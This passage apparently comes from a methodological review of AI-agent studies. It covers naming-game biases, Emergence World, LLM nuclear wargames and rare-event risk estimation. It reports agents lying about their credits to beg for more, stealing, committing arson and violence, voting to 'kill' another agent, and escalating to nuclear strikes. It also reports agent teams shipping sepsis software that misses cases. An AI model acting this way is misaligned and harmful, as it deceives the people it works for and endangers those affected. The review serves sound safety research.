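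| Agent's first two interactions | Chooses M next | Chooses Q next |
|---|---|---|
| Played M and met Q, then played Q and met M | 84.8% | 15.2% |
| Played Q and met M, then played M and met Q | 54.9% | 45.1% |

The two histories are mirror images, so an agent with no preference would choose M after the first as often as Q after the second. Instead, agents chose M more often than Q after both. Across the eight most likely histories, they chose M 56.3% of the time on average. More agents then encountered M, matched on it and repeated it, until the whole group used it.

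Ashery and colleagues describe this as collective bias without individual bias, but the individual agents are unbiased only when their memories are empty. The asymmetry in the table is a property of a single agent, which the researchers found by giving one model different histories. A tester could detect some group biases without simulating a group, by testing one agent on the histories it is likely to encounter. It is hard to know which histories those are, because the number of possible histories multiplies with every interaction.

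The bias also affected how easily a group switched names. Once all agents had agreed on a name, the researchers added agents that always used the other one. The share of these added agents needed to switch the group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the group's starting name. Llama-3.1 groups that started on the weaker name switched to the stronger one without any added agents.

Critics have proposed that behaviour like this can't be distinguished from data leakage, in which models repeat something from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) disputes this. A model may well have learned from descriptions of naming games that players end up agreeing, but that wouldn't explain why Ashery and colleagues still found agreement biased towards certain names when the names were random strings of six characters.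 They also found the asymmetry in a version of Llama-3.1 without instruction tuning, so post-training is not its only source. The four models are now old, and their particular preferences are unlikely to carry over to current models.

### Agents that all make the same choice

Agents can affect a group's result even when they never exchange a message, because copies of one model tend to respond to the same information in the same way. If n agents each choose an option with probability p, and the correlation between any two choices is ρ, the variance of the number who choose it is

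n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For nine agents, the variance in how many choose a given option is nine times as high when they all choose alike (ρ = 1) as when they choose independently (ρ = 0), though the average is the same. But where agents share something with limited capacity, nine agents crowding onto one option is much worse than an even spread.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates this effect. Groups of nine agents chose which resource to request, and each group had eight jobs to complete. Every prompt included a number. In one condition, all nine agents received the same number, and in the other, each received a different one. Both conditions used the same set of prompts, so they differed only in which agents were grouped together.

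With a model called Sol, agents requested the resource labelled A in 160 of 216 cases when they shared a number and in 158 when their numbers differed, so a test of individual agents would have found almost no difference between the conditions. Yet no group finished all eight jobs with a shared number, while 9 of 24 groups did with different numbers. With Gemini, the number of groups that finished rose from 1 to 13. Using different numbers doesn't work for every model, though, since Haiku agents chose A in every condition.

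A message sent to everyone can have a similar effect. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning led the main population of agents to avoid the less-crowded road, which was costly for the group. Mixing agents with people reduced the total cost, but when most participants were agents, the agents had higher costs than the people.

### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

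Agents working towards a common goal can do worse than one of them would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, all running on the same Claude model. The team's project manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each programmer, and the programmers couldn't message one another.

One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Under the instructions, the software had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients meant an average cost of at least $1,445. The safety score was the share of cases caught. The other main task was to write a news recommender that had to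 trade off views against misinformation.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. On the sepsis task, the team's safety score with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, was 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others ranged from 12 to 17. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicted how much worse its team would do on another.

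The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, found that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24.1 points higher than the team on the sepsis task. Controlling for those three behaviours in a regression reduced the gap to 3.9 points.

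That figure may be too high. The model that read the transcripts was given the number of cases each program had missed before it began, which could have influenced what it counted as a discovery or a fix, even though it had to support each judgement with a quotation. The behaviours also weren't assigned at random, so something else about a run could have produced both more testing and a better program. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

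The experiments with different team designs are stronger evidence, because there the researchers changed the cause themselves:

- The most reliable design combined a safety lead, a programmer with the authority to change any part of the program, with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task it brought every model's team back to the single agent's range. On the news task it fell short only with Opus 4.6, which was still 8 points behind.
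- A safety lead alone worked for three of the five models on the sepsis task. The document alone helped modestly and inconsistently, and it didn't increase testing. It seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.
- A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.
- Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't either.

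The failures fit the explanation, because a programmer who checks a colleague's module still doesn't see what the complete program does to patients, and when eight programmers are all responsible, each can expect another to act. In the terms used for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the information that would have changed an agent's behaviour was either never in its input or was there only when the task seemed to belong to someone else.

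All five models were Claude models. The reference was the single agent's choice, which may not be the right balance between lives and costs. A smaller test with business consulting proposals, some for unethical clients, also found a clear gap for Opus 4.1, and an independent ethics lead closed it.

### Agents that work for different people

Coordination is harder when each agent has its own user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of such agents with one coordinator that served all the users. It tested up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, in 77 scenarios, and normally ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

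In one setting, 4 to 16 agents acting as researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible value when they could send messages and 7% when they could not, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Larger teams were also more passive, with the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever took an action falling from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

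Letting agents message each other sometimes made results worse. In a simulated clinic, where agents had to find appointments for urgent patients in a full calendar, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without messages and 69.5% with them. Without messages, the agents could still share information through the patients' notes. Agents often had all the relevant facts but didn't act on them. When Opus 5 teams missed a patient's deadline, they had usually booked a later appointment instead of moving a routine one.

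In a third setting, messages could be sent to an agent and still have no effect. Personal assistants arranged a group order or booking for which one user had made a specific request. In 94% to 99% of completed cases, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request or already had it. But the request was in that agent's prompt when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases, because agents could place an order while messages were still waiting. The order met the request in 56% to 68% of cases when it was in the prompt, compared with 19% to 36% when it was not.

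Paliskara and colleagues tested remedies by rerunning cases that had failed. They sensibly included reruns with no change:

| | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a designated lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Nobody can order with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Nearly half of the Opus 5 failures disappeared by chance. Without the first row, a study would have credited the lead with a large improvement that was almost entirely run-to-run variance. Blocking orders until the agent had read its messages made a real difference.

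A lead did help with the computing budget. When instructed to rank jobs by value, teams with a lead beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. In the clinic, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when they were instructed to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from any caller. A coordinator without those instructions succeeded 84.3% of the time. The right remedy depended on which part of the process failed, and adding a lead helped only where nobody was setting priorities.

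### Emergence World

In the longest of these simulations, agents could influence one another for two weeks. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed them in a town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, including tools for voting, stealing, punching and setting fire to buildings. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson. Agents needed energy to stay alive and could pass laws with 70% of the vote.

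The company behind the project, Emergence AI, set up five worlds with ten agents each and ran them for 15 days. In four of the worlds all the agents used the same model, and the fifth mixed all four models:

| World | Alive after 15 days | Violence, theft and arson | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rapid, until all had died by day 4 | 4 |
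| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rising throughout | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | Rapid at first, then level | 12 |

Akkil and colleagues ran each world "several times" but don't say how many, and the published figures come from one representative run per world. They report that the general outcome was the same in every repetition, though the exact numbers varied.

As with the party in Smallville, a single run shows that an outcome is possible but not how likely it is. If an outcome occurs in all of n independent runs, the 95% lower limit on its probability is 0.05^(1/n), which is 5% for one run, 37% for three and 74% for ten. Ten agents in one world aren't ten independent observations, because they react to one another and one early fight could set off all the later ones. The published Grok run by itself is therefore compatible with a world that usually survives. The unpublished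 repetitions make that less plausible, and a contrast as stark as the one between no crimes and constant violence probably reflects the models. But the data can't establish how often a Grok world collapses, or whether two worlds with less extreme results would rank the same way in another run.

Akkil and colleagues say they make no statistical claims about model rankings. The headline of Angelo's Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026), nevertheless called Claude "the safest". Even within these runs, the ranking depends on the measure, since the Claude world had the most verified deceptions. In most of these, an agent begged for credits, claiming to have none left when it still had some. Comparing totals is misleading, though, because the worlds lasted for different lengths of time. Per agent per day, the ten Claude agents produced 0.12 deceptions over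 15 days, and the Grok agents produced at least 0.10 over at most four days.

The mixed world was meant to test whether agents adapt to their neighbours. Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions among themselves and in 0.4% in the mixed world. The corresponding rates were 5.3% and 4.2% for Gemini agents, and 0% and 0.04% for Claude agents. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it.

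The other experiments make that conclusion plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. The change among the Claude agents consists of three actions by one agent, and the Grok figure comes from three agents in one run. Agents with the same model also differed widely within the mixed world, where two Gemini agents committed 114 and 102 violations and the third committed 3. With differences that large between copies of one model, a few agents could easily behave differently in another world by chance. To separate the influence of neighbours from chance, researchers would need to repeat both the mixed and the single-model worlds many times and compare whole worlds.

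Emergence AI ran a sequel with staged shocks such as phishing attacks and false information. According to Wallstreetcn's *Study Shows AI Agents Lied, Stole and Voted to "Kill" Their Own Kind in a Simulation*, a Chinese news brief based on Bloomberg's reporting, the sequel ran seven identical worlds with different models for 16 days. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The brief doesn't report how often this happened, how many times each world ran, or whether there was a matching world without the false information. That comparison would be needed to tell whether the false information caused the vote.

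## Do models escalate in wargames because of the model or because of the game?

Several studies have put language models in charge of imaginary countries and found that they escalate from diplomacy to threats to force, sometimes including nuclear weapons. If the model causes this, it may be just as aggressive in other settings, but if the game's rules, goals or available actions cause it, changing them could make the behaviour disappear. Researchers disagree about which is the cause, and most studies so far have changed too many things at once to tell.

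### Eight nations and 27 actions

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which eight agents, all using the same model, governed invented nations for 14 days. Each day, every agent wrote down private reasoning and chose up to three actions, plus any number of messages, from a menu of 27 that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model then summarised the consequences for everyone. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

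They scored every action: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear weapons. A nation's score for the day was the sum over its actions. All the models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly afterwards. GPT-3.5's average score in the scenario without an incident rose from 10.15 to 26.02, and some runs jumped by more than half in a single day. The table shows averages for that scenario:

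| | Violent actions | Nuclear actions | Escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

The escalation score can be misleading because it sums a model's actions, so a government that constantly arms itself can score higher than one that occasionally launches a missile. In this scenario, GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, even though GPT-4 never chose violence and Llama-2-Chat sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took about three times as many actions.

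GPT-4-Base, which is GPT-4 without post-training, once justified a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." This is weak evidence that post-training restrains a warlike model, because the base model was also badly confused. Its private reasoning included the opening text of *Star Wars* and the words "blahblah blahblah blah". A program that picked from the 27 actions at random would choose each one 3.7% of the time, so the model's 7% rate of choosing nuclear attacks may reflect confusion as much as aggression.

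Even the scenario without an incident was not very peaceful, because the nations had conflicting goals. Orange, for example, wanted to "expand its territory to its historic borders by all available means". Orange, Red, Blue and Purple tended to take the most severe actions whichever model played them, while Green, Pink and Yellow were rarely as violent.

Rivera and colleagues also removed the goals from the prompt. This significantly reduced GPT-3.5's violent and nuclear actions, which suggests that the goals were part of the cause. It made no significant difference to GPT-4 or Claude 2.0, but those two took almost no severe actions even with the goals included.

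### A comparison with human experts

None of those games had human players, so they can't show whether people would have escalated less under the same rules. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national-security experts, who played in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. They first set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Across the two moves, they could choose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear.

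For the simulated teams, a single model wrote a discussion among six advisers and then stated their decision. The advisers' backgrounds came from data on 107 of the human experts. There was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 actions, compared with 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

Whether the models looked more aggressive than the human experts depended partly on the length of the simulated discussion. Lamparth and colleagues measured aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. Adding a discussion made the models' choices more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts. With longer discussions, GPT-4o tended to choose more aggressively than the experts did.

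The president's instructions also affected the models' behavior, though not always as intended. The president had three priorities: protecting American service members, limiting damage to the ships, and avoiding escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the prompt included these priorities. It may have put the most weight on the first, which the prompt ranked highest.

Character descriptions, in contrast, had no detectable effect. None of the three models chose significantly different actions when the researchers described every member of a team as a "strict pacifist" rather than an "aggressive sociopath". They ran 80 games per version, so if the games were independent, a difference of about 16 percentage points in how often teams chose an action would usually have been significant. Smaller effects may exist, but one would expect pacifists and sociopaths to act very differently.

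Personas changed behaviour considerably in some of the experiments described earlier, but here one model wrote all six parts, and the advisers hardly ever disagreed. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". The models may have been writing a typical meeting of senior officials whatever the prompt said about the people in it.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) made this question prominent. In its wargames, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

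In every turn, an agent first assessed the situation and then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, which the agents saw only as descriptions, without the numbers:

| Level | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight kinds of concession, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
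| 0 | Return to the positions held before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military measures |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signalling, posturing, demonstration and threat |
| 450 to 725 | Three levels of limited nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threat to destroy cities, and a final warning |
| 1000 | All-out nuclear war |

No agent chose any of the eight concessions. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may make models unwilling to give way.

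The rules offer a simpler explanation. The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two levels, with some exceptions for empty nuclear threats. A lead of 5 points won the game, so conceding was a way to lose. The game also tracked territory and military forces but not civilian deaths, so a nuclear strike had fewer consequences in the game than it would in reality.

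Some of the prompts also called for escalation. In the first-strike scenario, agents read that hesitation meant total annihilation and that "Success requires decisive nuclear action", so an agent that launched a nuclear strike was doing what the prompt recommended.

The design still gives some evidence that the model matters, because Payne kept the scenario the same while changing the players. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini climbed to level 850 in a 16-turn game. GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went above 125 in 40 turns. These are single games, but the rules can't explain the differences between them.

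### What the "95%" counts

The most widely reported result of this study is a figure of 95%, but accounts differ on what it measures. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to signalling in its headline, but quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for general readers, Payne writes that "almost all games" involved battlefield nuclear weapons.

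Both versions come from the paper, which uses the same percentage for two different counts. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which means an action at level 125 or above, in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side did in all 21. An action at level 450 or above, which Payne labels "tactical use", also occurred in 20 of the 21 games.

That label is too broad because levels 850 and 950 are also above 450, but they are threats, which an agent can make without firing anything. Payne mentions three cases of agents making strategic threats before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold. The number of games in which an agent used a nuclear weapon could therefore be lower than 20.

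The figure also counts games, not decisions. An average game had about 16 turns and therefore about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If an agent chooses level 450 or above with probability p each time, independently, the chance that a game contains at least one such choice is

1 − (1 − p)³¹

The chance of at least one such action in a game reaches 95% when p, the chance per decision, is only about 9%, so the 95% figure is compatible with agents that avoid these actions in about 91% of decisions. The blog post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* gives a consistent figure, taken from one of Payne's charts: even the most aggressive model chose such actions at most 11% of the time. A player choosing at random from the 30 options would pick one of the six at or above 450 in 20% of decisions, and at least once in 99.9% of games of this length. One decision in ten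 would still be an appalling rate for a real government, but it describes the agents' behaviour better than the 95% figure does.

### Accidents that only went up

Some of the actions in these counts were not the models' choices. Payne wanted to imitate the confusion of a real crisis, so the software sometimes raised an agent's action by one to three rungs, and never lowered one. This could happen only to actions at level 125 or above, with a probability of 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. The affected agent was told that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the result. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

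Three games ended in all-out nuclear war (1000), two of them because of accidents. In those two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen the final warning (950) and an expanded campaign of tactical strikes (725), and the software raised both choices to 1000. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war.

The blog post's main criticism is that Payne's totals nevertheless treat the raised actions as the models' behaviour. The table of thresholds counts GPT-5.2 as reaching strategic war in 14% of its games, although it never chose to. Payne also writes at one point that GPT-5.2 "proved willing to reach 1000". He explains several times elsewhere that the two cases were accidents, so the paper doesn't hide the problem. But a reader who looks only at the table would rank GPT-5.2 as the most willing to start an all-out war, when it chose to do so no more often than Claude did.

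Simulating accidents is reasonable, and an experimenter could separate the model's choices from the game's effects by recording both the chosen action and the executed action. For Payne's data, this would correct the totals but not the effects of accidents on later moves. An opponent that saw an accidental nuclear strike might have chosen to answer with one of its own, but in a situation the software had created. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to run the games again without accidents, or with accidents that reduce an action's severity as often as they increase it.

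### The reversal under deadlines

Payne's most interesting finding is that the models' fortunes reversed when a scenario had a deadline. In nine games, the agents knew only that play would stop after 40 turns at the latest. In the other twelve, the scenario set a limit of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the records were:

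| | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

Claude won all three games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one, but six games are only weak evidence that the deadline mattered. Suppose it made no difference and Claude was going to win three of the six games anyway. Those wins could fall in 20 equally likely ways, and in two of them all three wins fall in the same condition. A split this extreme would therefore have a probability of 2/20, or 0.10. This is the two-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test, and it is the lowest possible with three games in each condition.

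GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one. The same test on this full record gives a p-value of 0.06. But its opponents also differed. Three of the four games without a deadline were against Claude, the strongest player in those scenarios, while five of the eight with a deadline were against Gemini.

There is better evidence that GPT-5.2's own behaviour changed. Against other models, it reached level 450 or above in one of four games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline (p ≈ 0.02). It also cited the deadline in its explanations. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" and that the alternative to nuclear use was certain defeat.

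Even if the change is real, the deadline may not have caused it. Each of the seven scenarios either always had a deadline or never did, and the ones with deadlines included an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. Those situations might have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive even without a time limit. Payne acknowledges this in a footnote but considers the deadline the more likely explanation. The paper also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. That is the right comparison, but the published list of 21 games includes no such rounds. Running every scenario with and without a deadline would answer the question directly.

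### Three explanations for escalation

Payne attributes much of the behaviour to the models themselves, arguing that each has a strategic character formed partly by post-training. Human raters tend to reward cautious and harmless answers, which could explain why GPT-5.2 held back when it had time. Payne suggests that this training sets a high threshold for escalation rather than prohibiting it, and that the prospect of certain defeat can push a model over the threshold. The explanation fits the games, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare GPT-5.2 with a version that lacks this training.

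Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for an explanation in the text that models learn from. The classic works of nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on being believed, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. A model trained on this text would have seen many more examples of escalation than of restraint. Rivera and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation two years earlier and said that it needed testing.

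Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models show little about how people would fight a nuclear war. They say Payne proposes that post-training makes models escalate, but Payne's hypothesis about GPT-5.2 is that post-training causes its restraint.

The third explanation is that the game's objectives cause the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe a wargame between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. They tried three versions:

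- With both countries setting their own goals, there were nuclear demonstrations but no war.
- When Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, the countries found a way out of the crisis without even a demonstration.
- When Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson played each version only a few times and say that their runs can't distinguish between the explanations. If they had run each version three times, with nuclear use in no runs of the second version and all runs of the third, the p-value would again be 0.10. Their game also differed from Payne's because players described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu.

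These explanations could all be partly right. Training text could give a model a disposition to escalate, post-training could change it, and the objective could determine whether it appears. For example, a model might learn a great deal about nuclear coercion from its training text but apply that knowledge only when told to win.

Some older evidence suggests that models can escalate without having learned from text. Both Rivera and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues cite historical research finding that early computerised wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use than games between people. Those computer models weren't trained on books about strategy. Their calculations presumably left out the human toll of a nuclear war, much as Payne's scoring does.

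The training-text explanation can be tested, however. Researchers could further train copies of an open model on texts about deterrence, texts about ending wars, or unrelated material, then have each copy play the same game. Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese state media, described earlier, used this method to study political opinions. Without such a test, we can't conclude that a model made a threat because its training data contained many texts about threats.

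### Experiments that hold the game still

One way to see what the model contributes is to ask many models the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation. In those 76, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: don't escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The researchers put different real countries in the decision-maker's role, shuffled the options each time, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

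The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly in how they answered the escalation questions. All the models saw the same scenarios and options, and they were not in a game where they could prompt one another to escalate, so these differences must come from the models or the systems that serve them.

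But on whether a country should build nuclear weapons, none of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly, so "aggressive" doesn't describe a model across all nuclear questions. Averages can also be misleading, because Gemini was both the most likely to choose no escalation (58%) and the most likely to choose nuclear use (1.9%).

Part of the gap between the 1.9% rate and Payne's 95% arises because the first is a share of single answers and the second is a share of whole games. If an agent used nuclear weapons in 1.9% of its decisions, independently, 45% of games with 31 decisions would include nuclear use at least once. The comparison is rough because decisions late in a game depend on what the opponent has already done.

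The configuration also mattered in this benchmark. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which may reflect a stereotype or a reasonable judgement about a weak state with few alternatives. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, so chance also played a large part.

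*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) isolates a single cause even more strictly by changing only the language of the prompt. The model advises Alpha, the only country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a ten-round game. The first nine rounds are a fixed history, identical for every model. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese than in English.

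The game's objectives can't explain that difference, because they were the same in both languages. Differences between Japanese and English writing about nuclear weapons might explain it, and so might uneven post-training. The experiment is weaker evidence of whether a model is aggressive overall. Launching was always the best move under the rules, so a model that launched could have been aggressive or just playing well.

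The researchers also had to present the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike. So a refusal could make a model look peaceful in one version of a test without showing what it would choose in the other.

### An experiment to separate menus from goals

League and Dawson propose to test their explanation with one scenario and one fixed version of a model, so that an update can't change the results halfway through. The players would either choose from a menu or describe their moves freely, and they would either set their own goals or receive them from the game. Crossing the two gives four versions, which together would need a few hundred runs. The table shows five patterns that could emerge, using invented rates of nuclear use:

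| Free moves, own goals | Free moves, assigned goals | Menu, own goals | Menu, assigned goals | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 5% | 60% | Assigned goals cause the escalation |
| 5% | 5% | 60% | 60% | The menu causes it |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 60% | It takes both together |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Something common to all four versions causes it, such as the model or the scenario |
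| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | This model doesn't escalate much in this scenario |

The researchers need all four versions to detect the third pattern. If they changed only the goals and always allowed free moves, they would see 5% both times and conclude that goals don't matter. The interaction between the two factors is the effect of assigning a goal when there is a menu, minus its effect when moves are free. In the third row, this is 55 points minus 0.

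A few hundred runs would be enough to detect large effects. With 300 runs, each of the four versions would get 75. If nuclear weapons appeared in about half the games, the researchers could estimate the average effect of assigning goals to within about 11 percentage points. The interaction would have a margin of about 23 points, because it compares two differences, each estimated from half the runs.

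If players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, someone has to decide what those moves mean. An adjudicator might treat "prepare all available forces" as a nuclear alert or as a routine mobilisation. Switching from a menu to free moves would therefore also change how the game interprets actions. Researchers could reduce this problem by writing out the menu choices as ordinary orders and having the same adjudicator interpret them too.

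League and Dawson go too far when they write that, if the structure of the game turns out to cause the escalation, the earlier studies measured "the harness, not the models". An order to settle a border dispute on favourable terms doesn't require nuclear weapons, and one model might negotiate where another launches a strike. Their experiment would use only one model and leave the comparison between models to a later study, so it would show how much that model responds to a goal, but not whether others would respond the same way. Including a second model from the start would double the cost, but it would show whether the effect of the goal depends on the model.

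The scoring rule should be tested separately, because in Payne's game it rewarded escalation whether or not the prompt assigned a goal. Researchers could run the same scenarios with a rule under which the side that escalates more doesn't automatically gain territory, and both sides lose if either launches a nuclear strike. If the agents still used nuclear weapons about as often, the rewards for escalation could no longer explain it. If they began to make concessions, their refusal to do so in Payne's games would look like an ordinary attempt to win.

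## How can the probability of a rare extreme action be estimated?

The wargame agents in the previous section chose nuclear options often enough for researchers to count them. An agent that launches a strike in one game out of 10,000 would probably launch none in an ordinary set of test games. The tester would then record a rate of zero, the same as for an agent that strikes once in a billion games. If the agents struck at those rates over a million real decisions, the first would launch about 100 strikes and the second would almost certainly launch none.

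### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent plays n independent games and never strikes. If it strikes with probability p in each game, it had a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of producing this record. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 games the bound is 0.99%, and for any large n it is close to 3/n. So 300 games without a strike don't rule out an agent that strikes in almost one game out of 100.

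By the same arithmetic, if the chance of a strike is one in 10,000 per game, a tester needs about 30,000 games for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The two-day Smallville simulation cost thousands of dollars, so 30,000 runs on that scale would cost tens of millions.

Estimating the probability p of a strike takes even more games than seeing one strike. If we count the strikes in n games, the standard error as a fraction of p is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 strikes. If p is one in 10,000, that takes about a million games. If p is one in a billion, it takes about 100 billion, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

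### Rare inputs and rare outputs

An action can be rare because few inputs trigger it, or because it has a low probability on every input. Suppose Model A and Model B from the first section now strike less often. Model A always strikes on one briefing in 10,000 and never on the others. Model B strikes with a probability of one in 10,000 on every briefing.

Repeating a single briefing would almost certainly miss a strike by Model A. Using a new briefing for each of 30,000 runs gives a 95% chance of seeing a strike, whichever model is being tested. If a strike occurs, the tester can rerun that briefing to learn which kind of model it is.

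This also affects the upper bound. Suppose the 300 clean games come from ten personas, with 30 games each. The 1% bound then applies only to the average strike rate of those ten personas. If some other personas always lead to a strike, their share could be as high as 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), because the tester has sampled only ten personas.

Early research on estimating such probabilities in language models focused on rare inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random text to models with one to four layers at temperature 0 and estimated how often the models would output a particular token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method was limited to 65,536 model calls. Plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero, which can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from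 one of 10⁻²⁰.

To study rare outputs, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent the same 313 harmful requests to five open models over and over. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful reply:

| | One reply at temperature 0 | At least one of 10,000 replies at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
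| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

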